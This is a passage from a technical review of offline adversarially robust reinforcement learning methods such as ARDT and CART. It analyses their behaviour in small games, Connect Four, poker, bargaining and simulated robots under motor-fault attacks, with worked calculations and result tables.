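$$L^{\alpha}(u)=\mathbb{E}\big[\,|\alpha-\mathbf 1(u>0)|\;u^{2}\big],$$

where u is the prediction minus the observed value and **1**(u > 0) is 1 if the prediction is too high and 0 otherwise. At the expectile level α = 0.01, a prediction that is too high costs 0.99u² and one that is too low costs 0.01u². Being too high is 99 times as costly, so the prediction moves close to the lowest observed value. A level of 0.99 does the opposite and approximates the maximum. A level of 0.5 gives ordinary regression, and ARDT then does much the same as ESPER.

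The full procedure has five steps.

1. Train two value networks to predict the observed returns-to-go. One network, Q(s,a), gives the value of the protagonist's action before the adversary replies. The other, Q(s,a,ā), gives the value after the reply ā.
2. Update Q(s,a,ā) toward the reward plus Q(s′,a′), where s′ and a′ are the next recorded state and action. Use the level 0.99, so that the result approximates the protagonist's best next action.
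3. Update Q(s,a) toward Q(s,a,ā) at the level 0.01, so that the result approximates the adversary's best reply. Alternate between this step and the previous one until the values from the end of the game have reached the beginning.
4. Replace every return-to-go in the log with Q(s,a).
5. Train a Decision Transformer on the relabelled log.

In Gambling, the estimate for the first arm should be 0.99 × (−15) + 0.01 × 5 = −14.8. The estimates are −5.93 for the second arm and 1 for the third. Only episodes with the third arm now have the label 1, so a policy conditioned on that label always plays the third arm.

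Tang and colleagues also use their theorem to justify the new labels. They argue that, with enough coverage, the adversary in the formula becomes approximately the optimal one. In Gambling it doesn't, because the label depends only on the chosen arm, so the adversary's replies in episodes with a given label are as random as in the rest of the log. The method is robust because, if the labels are correct, the action with the highest label is the maximin action. This doesn't depend on the theorem, which also can't be used to check whether the labels are correct.

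### Results in the three games

Tang and colleagues tested the methods in the two-action game, Gambling, and a longer game where the players move more than once. For each game, they recorded 100,000 episodes of random play. They repeated the training with 10 random seeds and tested the policies against an optimal adversary.

| Game | Decision Transformer | ESPER | ARDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two actions | fails at high targets | fails | reaches the maximin return |
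| Gambling | fails, even at a target of 1 | succeeds | reaches the maximin return |
| Several moves | fails at high targets | fails | reaches the maximin return |

In the two-action game, the Decision Transformer reached the best worst-case return when its target was about 1, so someone who already knew the value of the game could have chosen a target that achieved this return. Choosing the target this way fails in Gambling.

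The longer game tests whether ARDT can plan past the adversary's next reply. A reply that looks harmful may still leave the protagonist a good move, so a method that only looks for the worst next step would misjudge such a reply. In one training run, ARDT estimated a worst case of 4.9 for its preferred opening action and played that action with probability 0.99.

Tang and colleagues also varied the expectile level. Lower levels gave more robust policies in both the two-action game and the longer game, as the theory predicts.

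ARDT's robust training helped little in the longer game when the adversary was weaker. Against an adversary that played a random move 20% of the time and the optimal move otherwise, ARDT averaged 5.21, the Decision Transformer 5.19 and ESPER 4.67. The near tie between the first two is a little surprising because the Decision Transformer fails against the optimal adversary at high targets. Its performance depends heavily on the target, though, so a different target might explain the result.

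These results show that ARDT can correct for a random adversary. But random play is a favourable case, because an adversary with only two or three replies often picks its best one by chance.

### A rare refutation is diluted

A weak adversary may choose its best reply much less often than a random one would. Suppose the adversary has two replies to some action, worth 0 and 6 to the protagonist, and the bad one for the protagonist makes up a share p of the data. The exact minimum is 0. Setting the derivative of the expectile loss to zero gives the estimate

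$$m=\frac{6\,\alpha(1-p)}{(1-\alpha)\,p+\alpha(1-p)}.$$

At ARDT's level of 0.01, the results are:

| Share of the bad reply | Ordinary average | Estimated minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3 | 0.06 |
| 10% | 5.4 | 0.5 |
| 1% | 5.94 | 3 |
| 0.1% | 5.99 | 5.46 |

The estimate is a weighted average in which each bad reply counts 99 times as much as a good one. If 1% of replies are bad, there are 99 good replies for every bad one, so the two groups have equal total weight and the estimate is 3, halfway between 0 and 6. If a safe alternative were worth 1, ARDT would choose the risky action whenever fewer than about 4.8% of replies were bad.

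More data from the same adversary wouldn't change this, because the expectile estimate depends on the refutation's share of the data. If 50,000 episodes contain the action, a share of 1% means 500 examples of the refutation, which is ample evidence that it exists. Cui and Du's algorithm would put the worst case at 0, because its penalties depend instead on how many times a reply appears.

The problem gets worse if the refutation takes several moves. Suppose the adversary must make two correct replies in a row, each of which makes up 1% of the data at its step, and any other reply gives the protagonist 6. The position after the first correct reply is estimated at 3, so the opening action is estimated at (3 + 6)/2 = 4.5, although its true worst case is still 0.

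ARDT still works with a much weaker adversary in the log than ESPER needs. In Gambling, ESPER starts to prefer the first arm when −15 makes up less than 20% of that arm's outcomes. ARDT, with exact training, would start to prefer it only below about 0.25%. In a log of 100,000 episodes that uses the three arms equally, 0.25% is about 84 recorded losses of 15.

A random adversary can cause the same problem if it has many moves. If only one of a hundred replies is a refutation, a random adversary plays it 1% of the time. None of the three small games has nearly that many replies, so the experiments couldn't reveal this weakness.

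Lowering the expectile level to 0.001 improves the estimate for a share of 1% by reducing it from 3 to 0.54. But the estimate then depends mostly on the few lowest values in the data, including any that are low because of errors in the network. A very low level can also make a policy needlessly conservative against a weak opponent, as Tang and colleagues observed in Connect Four at a level of 0.01.

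### When ARDT mistakes luck for safety

The three games are deterministic, so the outcome depends only on the players' choices. Step 2 of ARDT is meant to find the protagonist's best next action by taking an approximate maximum over what happened next in the log. If chance also affects the next state, the maximum picks out the luckiest state along with the best action, so ARDT wrongly treats chance as something the protagonist controls.

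This problem was known from single-agent learning. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (2021), which used expectile regression to approximate the best recorded action, warns that a high value may come from a "lucky" transition to a good state. It therefore uses one network to take the maximum over actions and another to average over transitions.

Tang, Cheng and Kumar (2025), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games via Sequence Modeling*, apply this remedy to games. Their *Conservative Adversarially Robust Decision Transformer* (CART) has three value functions, each with one job:

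$$\begin{aligned}
V(s) &\approx \max_{a} Q(s,a) && \text{the protagonist's best action}\\
\bar Q(s,a,\bar a) &\approx \mathbb{E}\,[\,r+V(s')\,] && \text{the average over chance}\\
Q(s,a) &\approx \min_{\bar a}\bar Q(s,a,\bar a) && \text{the adversary's best reply}
\end{aligned}$$

The first and last use expectile regression, and the middle one uses ordinary regression. The rest of the method is the same as in ARDT. The values of Q(s,a) replace the returns-to-go in the log, and a Decision Transformer learns from the relabeled log.

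Their main example is a game with two stages. At the start, the protagonist can take a safe action worth 8 or a tempting one. After the tempting action, the adversary has two replies:

- One reply leads to a poor room with probability 0.9 and to a rich room with probability 0.1. In the poor room the protagonist can choose between payoffs of 5, 5 and 0, and in the rich room between 15, 1 and 2.
- The other reply always leads to the rich room.

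The adversary does best with the first reply. Even if the protagonist then chooses well, it averages 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 15 = 6, so it should take the safe 8.

The size of ARDT's error follows from the loss function. With random play, unlimited data and a level of 0.01 (0.99 for maximums), the two methods arrive at these values:

| | ARDT | CART | Exact value |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the reply that leaves the room to chance | 12.3 | 5.95 | 6 |
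| After the reply that leads to the rich room | 14.7 | 14.7 | 15 |
| Tempting action | 12.4 | 6.04 | 6 |
| Safe action | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The payoff of 15 appears in only one of every 30 episodes after the first reply, because the protagonist has to reach the rich room and then pick the right one of three payoffs at random. Even so, the level of 0.99 gives this payoff enough weight to dominate the estimate. ARDT therefore takes the tempting action and gets 6 on average against the best reply. An ordinary Decision Transformer with a target of exactly 8 would take the safe action, since the tempting action never returns 8, but whoever set the target would have to know to choose 8.

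ARDT can do well in games with chance events. Tang, Marques and colleagues tested it on a version of the two-action game in which the better action has its intended effect with probability 0.9 and otherwise leads to the same position as the worse one. The best possible worst-case return is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. ARDT scored 0.90 at the level 0.01 and 0.91 at 0.05, while the Decision Transformer scored 0.49 and ESPER 0.11. Misjudging the odds changes which action looks better in CART's game, but not in this one, where the only effect of chance is that the better action sometimes leads to the same position as the worse one.

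### How small CART's tests are

The experiments test CART on five versions of the two-stage game and one three-stage game. Each log holds 100,000 episodes of random play, which together include every possible line of play. At test time, the adversary plays optimally. Across the five two-stage games, CART had the highest average worst-case return and the least variation.

One of the five versions raises the rare payoff from 15 to 100 and keeps 8 as the target return. If nothing else in the game changed, the tempting action would be worth 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 100 = 14.5 against the adversary's best reply, so a return of 8 from the safe action would be a sign of too much caution.

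The three-stage game has random transitions at every stage and final rewards of 25, 10 and −15, but a simple policy solves it. Backward induction on the published probabilities shows that the protagonist's action 0 is at least as good as action 1 in every state if the adversary replies optimally. Always playing 0 therefore gets the maximin return, about 8.3.

CART also has the dilution problem, because it estimates the adversary's best reply the same way ARDT does. In the two-stage games, the adversary chooses each of its two replies half the time, so the tests don't show how CART handles a rare refutation combined with chance. That combination is harder than either problem alone, because a rare bad outcome should count in proportion to its probability if chance caused it but in full if the adversary chose it. The learner can tell these cases apart only if the log records the adversary's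 actions.

Tang, Cheng and Kumar suggest Kuhn and Leduc poker, two very small versions of poker, as the next tests. A larger network alone would not be enough for these games, because ARDT and CART both assume that the adversary sees the protagonist's action before it replies. They therefore give each action a single worst-case value and never calculate the benefit of being unpredictable. In the simultaneous coin game, heads and tails would both get a worst case of 0. With equal labels, the imitation step copies how often the protagonist chose each side in the log. If the protagonist showed heads 90% of the time, the trained policy would do the same, and an adversary that always showed tails would limit it to an average of 0.1, whereas tossing the coin guarantees an average of 0.5.

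## Experiments in Connect Four, where most play is missing from the log

In Connect Four, two players take turns dropping discs into a grid of seven columns and six rows, and the first to line up four wins. The game has roughly a trillion possible positions, according to *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer, 2026), and an ordinary log can contain only a tiny fraction of them. Because a computer can still work out the best move in any position, researchers can test a policy against a perfect opponent, which is rarely possible in a game of this size.

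The first player can force a win. Allen and Allis showed this independently in 1988, and *Strongly Solving 7 × 6 ConnectFour on Consumer Grade Hardware* (Böck, 2025) confirmed it with a complete table of won, drawn and lost positions. The winning first move is in the centre column. Against the best defence, the win takes 41 moves, 21 of them by the first player.

### The logs and the results

Tang and colleagues used Connect Four to compare ARDT, which conditions on estimated worst-case returns, with ESPER, which conditions on average returns, and the ordinary Decision Transformer. The protagonist always moved first. It received 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, and the target return was 1.

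Tang and colleagues recorded nine logs, one for each pairing of a 30, 40 or 50% optimal protagonist with a 10, 30 or 50% optimal adversary. A "30% optimal" player takes the solver's best move 30% of the time and otherwise picks a move at random. Each log holds a million steps. A step includes a move by each player and no game lasts more than 22 steps, so each log contains at least 45,000 games, but it covers at most about two in every million possible positions.

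Among policies trained on these logs, ARDT did better than the Decision Transformer against a 50% optimal adversary. Its lead was clearer when the adversary in the log was weaker than the one in the test.

The Decision Transformer's poor results might have been due to a lack of long, winning games to imitate. To check this, Tang and colleagues trained all three methods on a mixture of two kinds of play. In one, the protagonist was 30% optimal and the adversary 50% optimal. In the other, both were 90% optimal. The average returns were:

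| Test-time adversary | 30% optimal | 50% optimal | 70% optimal | 100% optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARDT | 0.55 | 0.11 | 0.02 | −1 |
| ESPER | 0.44 | 0 | −0.42 | −0.98 |
| Decision Transformer | 0.18 | −0.28 | −0.57 | −1 |

ARDT's lead over ESPER against the 50% optimal adversary is small compared with the standard deviation of ARDT's results (0.22). The lead is large and clear against the 70% optimal adversary.

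Among the players who produced the logs, a 30% optimal protagonist averaged −0.23 against a 50% optimal adversary, and a 50% optimal protagonist averaged −0.02. The Decision Transformer scored −0.28, slightly worse than the weaker of these players, although its log included near-optimal games. ARDT scored 0.11, slightly better than the stronger one.

### Every method loses to a perfect opponent

The last column of the table is the relevant one for the worst case. Since the first player can force a win, the maximin policy would score 1 there. ARDT and the Decision Transformer scored −1, and ESPER scored −0.98. Testing normally gives only an upper bound on the worst-case return, but −1 is the lowest possible return, so it is the exact worst-case return for ARDT and the Decision Transformer.

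Tang and colleagues write in their abstract that ARDT attains higher worst-case returns than comparable methods in large games and robot simulations where the log has gaps. The Connect Four results don't support this for games, because ARDT had no advantage against the perfect adversary.

They also claim that ARDT performs better against adversaries stronger than the one in the log. The nine smaller experiments support this when the recorded adversary was 10% or 30% optimal and the test adversary was 50% optimal. In the table, only the results against the perfect adversary can support the claim, because the mixed log already includes an adversary that is 90% optimal.

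The three policies may still differ in quality, because a perfect opponent punishes every serious mistake. Suppose a policy keeps its winning position on 80% of its moves, and any mistake loses the game. It would play 21 moves without a mistake in less than 1% of games and average −0.98. With 95% of its moves correct, it would still average −0.32. Testing against a perfect adversary therefore shows that none of the three policies is safe, but not which one makes the fewest mistakes.

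### Missing replies make bad moves look safe

ARDT takes its minimums and maximums over recorded actions only, so both can be wrong when the log has gaps:

$$\min_{\bar a\,\in\,\text{log}}Q(s,a,\bar a)\;\ge\;\min_{\bar a}Q(s,a,\bar a),\qquad \max_{a\,\in\,\text{log}}Q(s,a)\;\le\;\max_{a}Q(s,a).$$

The minimum over some of the replies can't be lower than the minimum over all of them, so missing replies can make a move look better than it is. Suppose a move has six harmless replies and one that wins for the adversary. If the log lacks the winning reply, the move looks safe. Missing moves cause the opposite error in the maximum, where a won position looks drawn or lost if the log lacks the protagonist's only winning continuation.

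ARDT's estimate of the true worst case can therefore be too high or too low. The two errors don't cancel in practice, because the policy favors moves with high estimates. It therefore tends to choose moves whose refutations are missing from the log, and a perfect adversary will then play those refutations. When an estimate is too low, the policy passes over a good move.

Chen, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Fictitious Self-Play for Competitive Games*, produced the same kind of overestimate in rock-paper-scissors by giving one player an extra action that works exactly like rock. This action appears in the log only once, against scissors, so its in-sample minimum is a win, although it loses to paper. A learner with no penalty for unfamiliar actions chose it every time. A penalty that kept the learner closer to the recorded play prevented the mistake.

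They also ran a test in Leduc poker that separates the effect of missing data from that of poor learning. They used an established equilibrium-finding algorithm to solve the part of the game that the log contained, as if the unrecorded actions didn't exist. When the log had large gaps, the resulting strategies were still far from equilibrium in the full game. This method doesn't rely on a network learning from the log, so missing data alone can cause a large loss.

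Other problems may have contributed to the Connect Four results. ARDT gives too little weight to refutations that are in the log but rare, as the calculations for the smaller games showed, and the network may imitate its training data imperfectly. Comparing ARDT's estimates with the solver's exact values would help separate these causes. Boige and colleagues make this kind of comparison for programs trained by self-play, measuring how far the learned values are from the true ones and how often a program turns a won position directly into a lost one.

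### How often a weak adversary plays a whole refutation

Exploiting a mistake in Connect Four can take many accurate moves, and a weak adversary will rarely make them all. For a rough estimate, suppose there are always seven legal moves and only one is best. A 30% optimal adversary then plays the best move with probability 0.3 + 0.7/7 = 0.4, since its random moves are sometimes the best ones. The probability that it makes ten correct replies in a row is 0.4¹⁰, or about 1 in 10,000.

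| Behaviour adversary | Chance of the best reply | Chance of ten in a row | Expected number in 45,000 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% optimal | 0.23 | 1 in 2.6 million | 0.02 |
| 30% optimal | 0.40 | 1 in 9,500 | 5 |
| 50% optimal | 0.57 | 1 in 270 | 167 |
| 90% optimal | 0.91 | 41% | 18,000 |

The real numbers could be higher or lower. Several replies may refute the same mistake, and refuting a mistake can take anywhere from one or two accurate replies to more than ten.

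Even five such games would be of limited help, because they would probably follow five different lines of play, and the learner needs refutations of the particular moves it is considering. If the protagonist in the log is also 30% optimal, the most likely line is the one in which both players always choose the best move, and each step has a probability of 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. After six steps, fewer than one of the 45,000 games is expected to still be on this line. Any line that includes a particular mistake by the protagonist is even rarer.

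Near-optimal play fills some of these gaps, because a 90% optimal adversary punishes most mistakes. But a 90% optimal protagonist makes few mistakes, choosing any particular wrong move only 1.4% of the time. In 45,000 games, a given mistake on the first move would appear about 640 times, a given pair of mistakes about 9 times, and a given set of three about 0.1 times. Such a log shows how an adversary exploits a single mistake, but a newly trained policy may make several in one game.

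The same arithmetic could explain why ARDT roughly breaks even against the 70% optimal adversary and loses to the perfect one. By this estimate, the 70% optimal adversary plays the best reply ten times in a row only 5% of the time, so it usually gives the protagonist a chance to recover from a mistake.

The log would have to be far larger to show a winning strategy against every reply. Even if the recorded protagonist followed one winning strategy throughout, the adversary could choose among 7⁶, or 117,649, sequences in its first six replies. That is more than twice the number of games in the log, although some sequences lead to the same position. Cui and Du's impossibility result also applies to turn-based games, so no algorithm can guarantee a near-equilibrium from every log with such gaps. A network can still do well if it generalises correctly from similar positions, but the proof does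 not guarantee that it will.

### Too much caution also fails

Assuming the worst about missing replies would make most estimates useless in Connect Four. Any unrecorded reply would count as a loss for the protagonist, so every estimate would be a valid lower bound, apart from network error.

Unless it won at once, a move would need all seven replies in the log to avoid the lowest possible value, −1. With a 30% optimal adversary, a move must appear about 45 times for the log to have a 95% chance of containing all seven replies. If the recorded protagonist is also 30% optimal, even the most likely line of play has that many examples only for the protagonist's first four moves. Nearly all later moves get −1. Working backwards from these values gives the opening moves −1 as well, including the winning move in the centre, so the learner has no basis for choosing among them.

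Tang and colleagues decided against pessimism because its settings are hard to tune, and ARDT ignores missing replies altogether. Another version of rock-paper-scissors, from Chen and colleagues, shows why intermediate caution can be better. One player's only recorded action is rock, and the other player is recorded beating it with paper. An unrecorded action can't do worse than a certain loss, so the first player should try one. A learner with a smaller penalty for unrecorded actions came closer to equilibrium than one with a larger penalty.

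ARDT can also be too cautious about the replies it has seen. Tang and colleagues made it more cautious in Connect Four by lowering its expectile level. Its results against a 50% optimal adversary improved at first and then got worse. At a level of 0.01, the policy was too conservative, though it still beat the Decision Transformer.

This makes sense against a half-random opponent. Suppose a move loses if the adversary finds two correct replies in a row and wins otherwise. A 50% optimal adversary finds both about a third of the time, so the move averages 0.35. A policy that assumes perfect replies would choose a certain draw instead and get 0, because the move would score −1 against a perfect adversary.

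The best expectile level therefore depends on the opponent. The paper lists 0.01 for its main experiments, so a higher level might have improved ARDT's scores against the weaker adversaries in the table. But a user who has only the log and doesn't know how strong the next opponent will be can't find the best level this way.

### Is random or expert play better data?

Expert games include strong replies but little variety, while random play is more varied but includes few strong replies. In *Offline Equilibrium Finding*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2022) mixed the two in different proportions to test which is more useful. Most of their tests used small card and dice games, including Kuhn poker and Leduc poker. They compared imitation with a *model-based method*, which trains a network to predict the next state and the rewards, then runs an ordinary equilibrium-finding algorithm in the game the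 network simulates.

In two-player poker, imitation moved further from equilibrium as the share of random play increased, while the model-based method did best with random data and worst with expert data. Random play eventually reaches every position in these games, so the network can learn the rules of the whole game. Expert play leaves out most mistakes and the replies to them, so the network has to predict outcomes that are not in its data. Such gaps can also make imitation exploitable, as in the grid game that Freihaut and colleagues tested.

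These predictions can lead the method to a wrong result even when the log has unilateral coverage. Li and colleagues give an example in which the network wrongly predicts a missing payoff, and the error creates an equilibrium that doesn't exist in the real game. They conclude that their method needs a log of every action in every state. Cui and Du's algorithm can work with less coverage because it penalises missing combinations instead of relying on a network's predictions.

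Li and colleagues also combined the two methods. They tried eleven weights, from pure imitation to the pure model-based policy, and kept whichever did best in the real game. The combination did at least as well as either method in every test, but this was almost guaranteed because both pure policies were among the candidates. Choosing the weight also required access to the real game, which an offline learner doesn't have.

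For this reason, Chen and colleagues left out the mixing step when they compared Li and colleagues' method with their own. Their own method gives more weight to recorded games that resemble play against a chosen opponent, learns a best response with a single-agent offline method, then updates the opponent and repeats. They tested it on five Leduc poker logs of 10,000 games each. Two logs came from random or mixed play and covered nearly the whole game. The other three came from mixtures of 20, 10 or 5 trained strategies and had more gaps.

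Every version of their method ended up closer to equilibrium than the alternatives. The model-based method often chose unrecorded actions when the log had gaps. Their method still relies on the single-agent learner to handle unfamiliar actions sensibly, because changing the weights can't add a reply that nobody made.

### When random play can't cover the game

Random data become less attractive when the game is too large for random play to explore. *Conservative Equilibrium Discovery in Offline Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Nguyen and Wellman, 2026) studies a bargaining game in which two players divide a set of items. Each player knows only its own values for the items, and the players take turns making offers until one accepts or they run out of turns. The logs contain 500 to 2,000 games, played either at random or by a mixture of five equilibrium strategies.

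Both players can benefit from a deal, so this isn't a zero-sum game. Nguyen and Wellman measure *regret*, which is how much a player could gain by switching to a best response. Regret shows how data quality matters when most play is missing, but it doesn't measure how much a hostile opponent could take from the protagonist.

Their method, COffeE-PSRO, trains several networks to predict rewards. Where the networks disagree, it treats the log as uninformative and subtracts a penalty from the predicted reward. During part of the training, it also looks for strategies whose outcomes it can predict with little uncertainty, however the other player replies. This is a practical counterpart to unilateral coverage. The table compares its regret with that of Li and colleagues' model-based method, with and without imitation, averaged over ten runs.

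| Log | Model-based | Model-based with imitation | COffeE-PSRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 random games | 5.09 | 3.85 | 4.23 |
| 1,000 random games | 3.74 | 2.96 | 2.40 |
| 2,000 random games | 3.28 | 2.83 | 1.66 |
| 500 equilibrium games | 2.38 | 2.82 | 2.02 |
| 1,000 equilibrium games | 1.19 | 1.92 | 1.10 |
| 2,000 equilibrium games | 1.40 | 1.92 | 0.88 |

All three methods had lower regret when trained on equilibrium play than on twice as many random games. Li and colleagues found the opposite for the model-based method in small poker games. The likely reason for the result here is that 2,000 random bargaining games cover only a small part of what could happen, and much of what they cover is irrelevant to good play. The equilibrium log may also have been unusually useful because it combined five strategies, making it more varied than a single expert's play.

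COffeE-PSRO had the lowest average regret with every log except the one with 500 random games. Nguyen and Wellman suggest that such a small log of weak play contains too little information to determine where caution is needed, so imitating part of it works about as well.

More caution didn't always help. With 1,000 random games and the other settings fixed, raising the penalty weight from 2 to 4 changed the average regret from 2.26 to 2.12, a difference well within the variation between runs. Raising it to 6 increased regret to 3.75. Larger penalties tended to make the predicted payoffs more accurate, but only because the learner kept to strategies that the networks modeled well and missed better ones. Nguyen and Wellman chose the weight by measuring regret in the real game and then used it for all six logs. They don't know whether the same value would work in a game with different rewards.

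## Experiments that attack the actions of simulated robots

With a robot, the adversary may be a fault that makes a motor push harder or more weakly than the policy commands, by any amount up to some limit, whereas the adversary in a board game chooses from a short list of legal moves. No solver gives the exact worst case for the robot, so experimenters have to search for a damaging fault.

### Searching for the worst motor fault

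Ayabe, Otomo and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness Evaluation of Offline Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control Against Action Perturbations*, attacked policies for three simulated walking robots: the one-legged Hopper, the two-legged HalfCheetah and the four-legged Ant. If the policy commands a list of motor forces a, the robot receives

$$a' = a + \delta\odot a,$$

where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. Each motor has its own entry in δ, between −0.3 and 0.3 for Hopper and HalfCheetah and between −0.5 and 0.5 for Ant. An entry of −0.3 means that the motor delivers 70% of the force the policy asks for. The fault stays the same throughout an episode, so this adversary moves once and never reacts to what the robot does.

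The search uses *differential evolution*, which improves a population of candidate faults by trial and error.

1. Start with random candidates: 45 for Hopper, 90 for HalfCheetah and 120 for Ant.
2. Build a rival to each candidate. Take the most damaging fault so far and add the difference between two other candidates, multiplied by a random factor between 0.5 and 1. Then mix the result with the old candidate, taking each entry from the new fault with probability 0.7.
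3. Run the trained policy with the rival fault for many episodes. If the average return is no higher than with the old candidate, the rival replaces it.
4. Repeat for 30 generations.

The three offline methods all stay close to the logged data. BCQ considers only actions that resemble recorded ones, TD3+BC adds a penalty for departing from recorded actions, and IQL learns values from recorded actions alone. The logs come from D4RL. The expert log records a well-trained policy, the medium log records a less-trained one, and the medium-expert log combines the two. For comparison, three online methods (PPO, SAC and TD3) were trained in the simulator. The table averages the returns over the three methods in each group.

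| Robot | Training | No fault | Random fault | Worst fault found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | Expert log | 10,814 | 7,756 | 595 |
| | Medium-expert log | 9,756 | 7,439 | 1,817 |
| | Medium log | 5,536 | 5,103 | 3,281 |
| | Online | 7,187 | 5,997 | 4,180 |
| Hopper | Expert log | 2,533 | 1,624 | 376 |
| | Medium-expert log | 2,289 | 1,359 | 462 |
| | Medium log | 1,733 | 1,389 | 649 |
| | Online | 3,039 | 2,036 | 426 |
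| Ant | Expert log | 4,467 | 3,090 | −1,280 |
| | Medium-expert log | 4,323 | 3,483 | 1,459 |
| | Medium log | 3,980 | 3,247 | 1,711 |
| | Online | 5,641 | 4,183 | 1,427 |

(For Hopper with the medium-expert log, the paper prints averages of 1,262 and 700 in the last two columns. Its own figures for the three methods give 1,359 and 462.)

On HalfCheetah, policies trained on the expert log lose 28% of their return to random faults and 94% to the worst fault found. Under the worst fault, policies trained on the medium log lose 41% and online policies lose 42%. On Hopper, the returns of both offline and online methods collapse. Hopper earns about one point per step for staying upright, plus points for speed. A full episode has 1,000 steps, so an average return of around 400 means that the robot usually falls early.

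Ayabe and colleagues conclude that offline methods are more vulnerable than online ones, mainly because of the offline setting itself. The results with expert logs support this for HalfCheetah and Ant. But offline policies trained on medium logs do better under attack than the online average on Hopper and Ant. The choice of log seems to matter more here than whether training was online or offline. The methods in the online average also differ widely. On HalfCheetah, PPO keeps 88% of its return and SAC only 37%.

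### Broader coverage or a slower gait?

Ayabe and colleagues attribute the advantage of the medium and medium-expert logs to coverage. To measure coverage, they sorted the entries of the expert and medium logs into 100 clusters of similar states and actions. Entries are spread more evenly over the clusters in the medium log than in the expert log for HalfCheetah and Ant, but the two logs look almost the same for Hopper.

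The explanation fits the theory of changed dynamics, which requires the log to cover states that are common under the worst dynamics. An expert runner rarely stumbles, so its log contains few recoveries. But policies trained on the medium log are also slower, and on HalfCheetah they get only half as much reward when there is no fault. A slower gait might be less affected by a weak motor, regardless of what the log covers.

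Coverage alone can't explain the results. On all three robots, policies trained on the medium-expert log do worse under attack than those trained on the medium log, even though the larger log contains all of the smaller one. Hopper would look like an exception if the misprinted value of 700 were used. Hopper also scores higher with the medium log than with the expert log (649 versus 376), even though the two logs barely differ in coverage.

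Speed isn't the whole explanation either. On HalfCheetah, TD3+BC scores almost the same without a fault whether it learns from the expert log (11,713) or the medium-expert log (11,729), but under attack it scores 1,227 with the expert log and 2,273 with the medium-expert log. On Ant, the averages without a fault are also close, at 4,467 and 4,323, but the averages under attack are −1,280 and 1,459. These two comparisons are the best evidence that additional data can help without slowing the robot down.

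The learning method also affects how well a policy withstands attack. Trained on the same medium log for Ant, the BCQ and TD3+BC policies both earn about 4,200 without a fault, but under attack BCQ's earns 2,597 and TD3+BC's only 1,206. Such comparisons between single methods are less certain than they look, because the reported standard deviations measure variation across 1,000 test episodes and don't show how much a second training run would differ.

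I would guess from these numbers that coverage and gait both contribute, but the experiment can't separate their effects. A cleaner test would record the same expert with and without occasional shoves. The shoves would add recoveries to the log without changing the gait.

### Altered actions with unaltered outcomes

Training with disturbances often makes online learners more robust. Ayabe and colleagues tried an offline version of this by multiplying the actions in the expert log by 1 + δ, where the fault δ was either random or a damaging one from their search. They left the recorded rewards and next states unchanged. The maximum fault was 0.3 for all three robots. Each cell gives the average return without a fault, then the average return under attack.

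| Robot | Original expert log | Randomly altered | Adversarially altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,533 / 376 | 2,525 / 444 | 454 / 333 |
| HalfCheetah | 10,814 / 595 | 8,687 / 437 | 857 / 21 |
| Ant | 4,467 / 1,689 | 4,438 / 2,036 | 1,069 / 233 |

The random alterations changed little except on HalfCheetah, where they made things worse. The adversarial alterations ruined the policies even without a fault.

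Suppose, for example, that the expert commanded a force of 0.6 from one motor and the robot took a good step. With δ = −0.3, the altered log falsely shows a command of 0.42 followed by the same step. A policy that copies this entry pushes too weakly when the motor is healthy. When the motor has the fault, the robot receives only 0.7 × 0.42 ≈ 0.29.

Policies trained on the adversarially altered logs did better with random faults than with none, which supports this explanation. On HalfCheetah, for example, the average rose from 857 to 1,805. Some random faults probably cancel part of the error that the policy learned from the log.

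Preparing a policy for a known fault would require changing the recorded actions in the opposite direction. The good step followed from a real force of 0.6, and a motor at 70% strength delivers that force if the policy commands 0.6/0.7 = 0.86. Dividing the recorded actions by 1 + δ therefore gives a log with correct outcomes for that fault, without new trials. But if the largest possible command is 1, the weakened motor cannot deliver more than 0.7. The resulting policy would also push too hard with a healthy motor, unless it could identify the fault from the robot's recent movements.

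The experiment shows that false outcomes in a log do harm. It provides very little evidence about logs recorded while an adversary was interfering, because the rewards and next states in those logs are the true consequences of the disturbed actions.

### Logs recorded against a trained adversary

Tang and colleagues used such logs to test ARDT, which conditions its policy on estimated worst-case returns. They tested it on Hopper, HalfCheetah and the two-legged Walker2D. The force on the robot is a weighted sum of the protagonist's and the adversary's commands, and the adversary can change its command at every step.

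They first trained protagonists and adversaries online, then recorded them playing each other and discarded episodes with low returns. This is an odd choice for a method that looks for the most damaging recorded replies, since the adversary presumably did the most damage in the discarded episodes. They then added episodes of partly random play, in ratios of 1:100, 1:10 and 1:1 to the remaining episodes. They tested each policy against eight adversaries trained online. The table gives the worst-case return against these adversaries, averaged over five training runs, with the standard deviation in brackets.

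| Robot | Random episodes | Decision Transformer | ESPER | ARDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | few | 112 (63) | 67 (6) | 478 (220) |
| | some | 330 (287) | 103 (12) | 482 (84) |
| | half | 299 (320) | 63 (12) | 332 (187) |
| Walker2D | few | 430 (32) | 381 (157) | 406 (40) |
| | some | 391 (21) | 427 (30) | 508 (62) |
| | half | 413 (55) | 503 (31) | 493 (109) |
| HalfCheetah | few | 1,416 (49) | 1,692 (63) | 1,509 (34) |
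| | some | 1,229 (171) | 1,726 (112) | 1,595 (138) |
| | half | 1,493 (33) | 1,700 (33) | 1,766 (151) |

ARDT has the highest average in five of the nine rows, ESPER in three and the Decision Transformer in one. Several of ARDT's leads are small compared with the spread between runs. For instance, when half the Hopper episodes are random, it leads the Decision Transformer by 33 points, while the standard deviations are 187 and 320. Its clearest lead is in the first row. Tang and colleagues also trained versions of all three methods that take the adversary's past actions as input, and among those ARDT leads in only three rows.

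ARDT still loses much of its return to these adversaries. On Hopper with half the episodes random, its return falls from 747 without an adversary to 332 in the worst case, while the Decision Transformer's falls from 809 to 299.

Tang and colleagues tried several target returns for each method and reported the best result, so all the numbers in the table are somewhat optimistic. This may have helped the Decision Transformer most, since in the small games it failed mainly when its target was too high. ARDT's advantage at a fixed target could therefore be larger.

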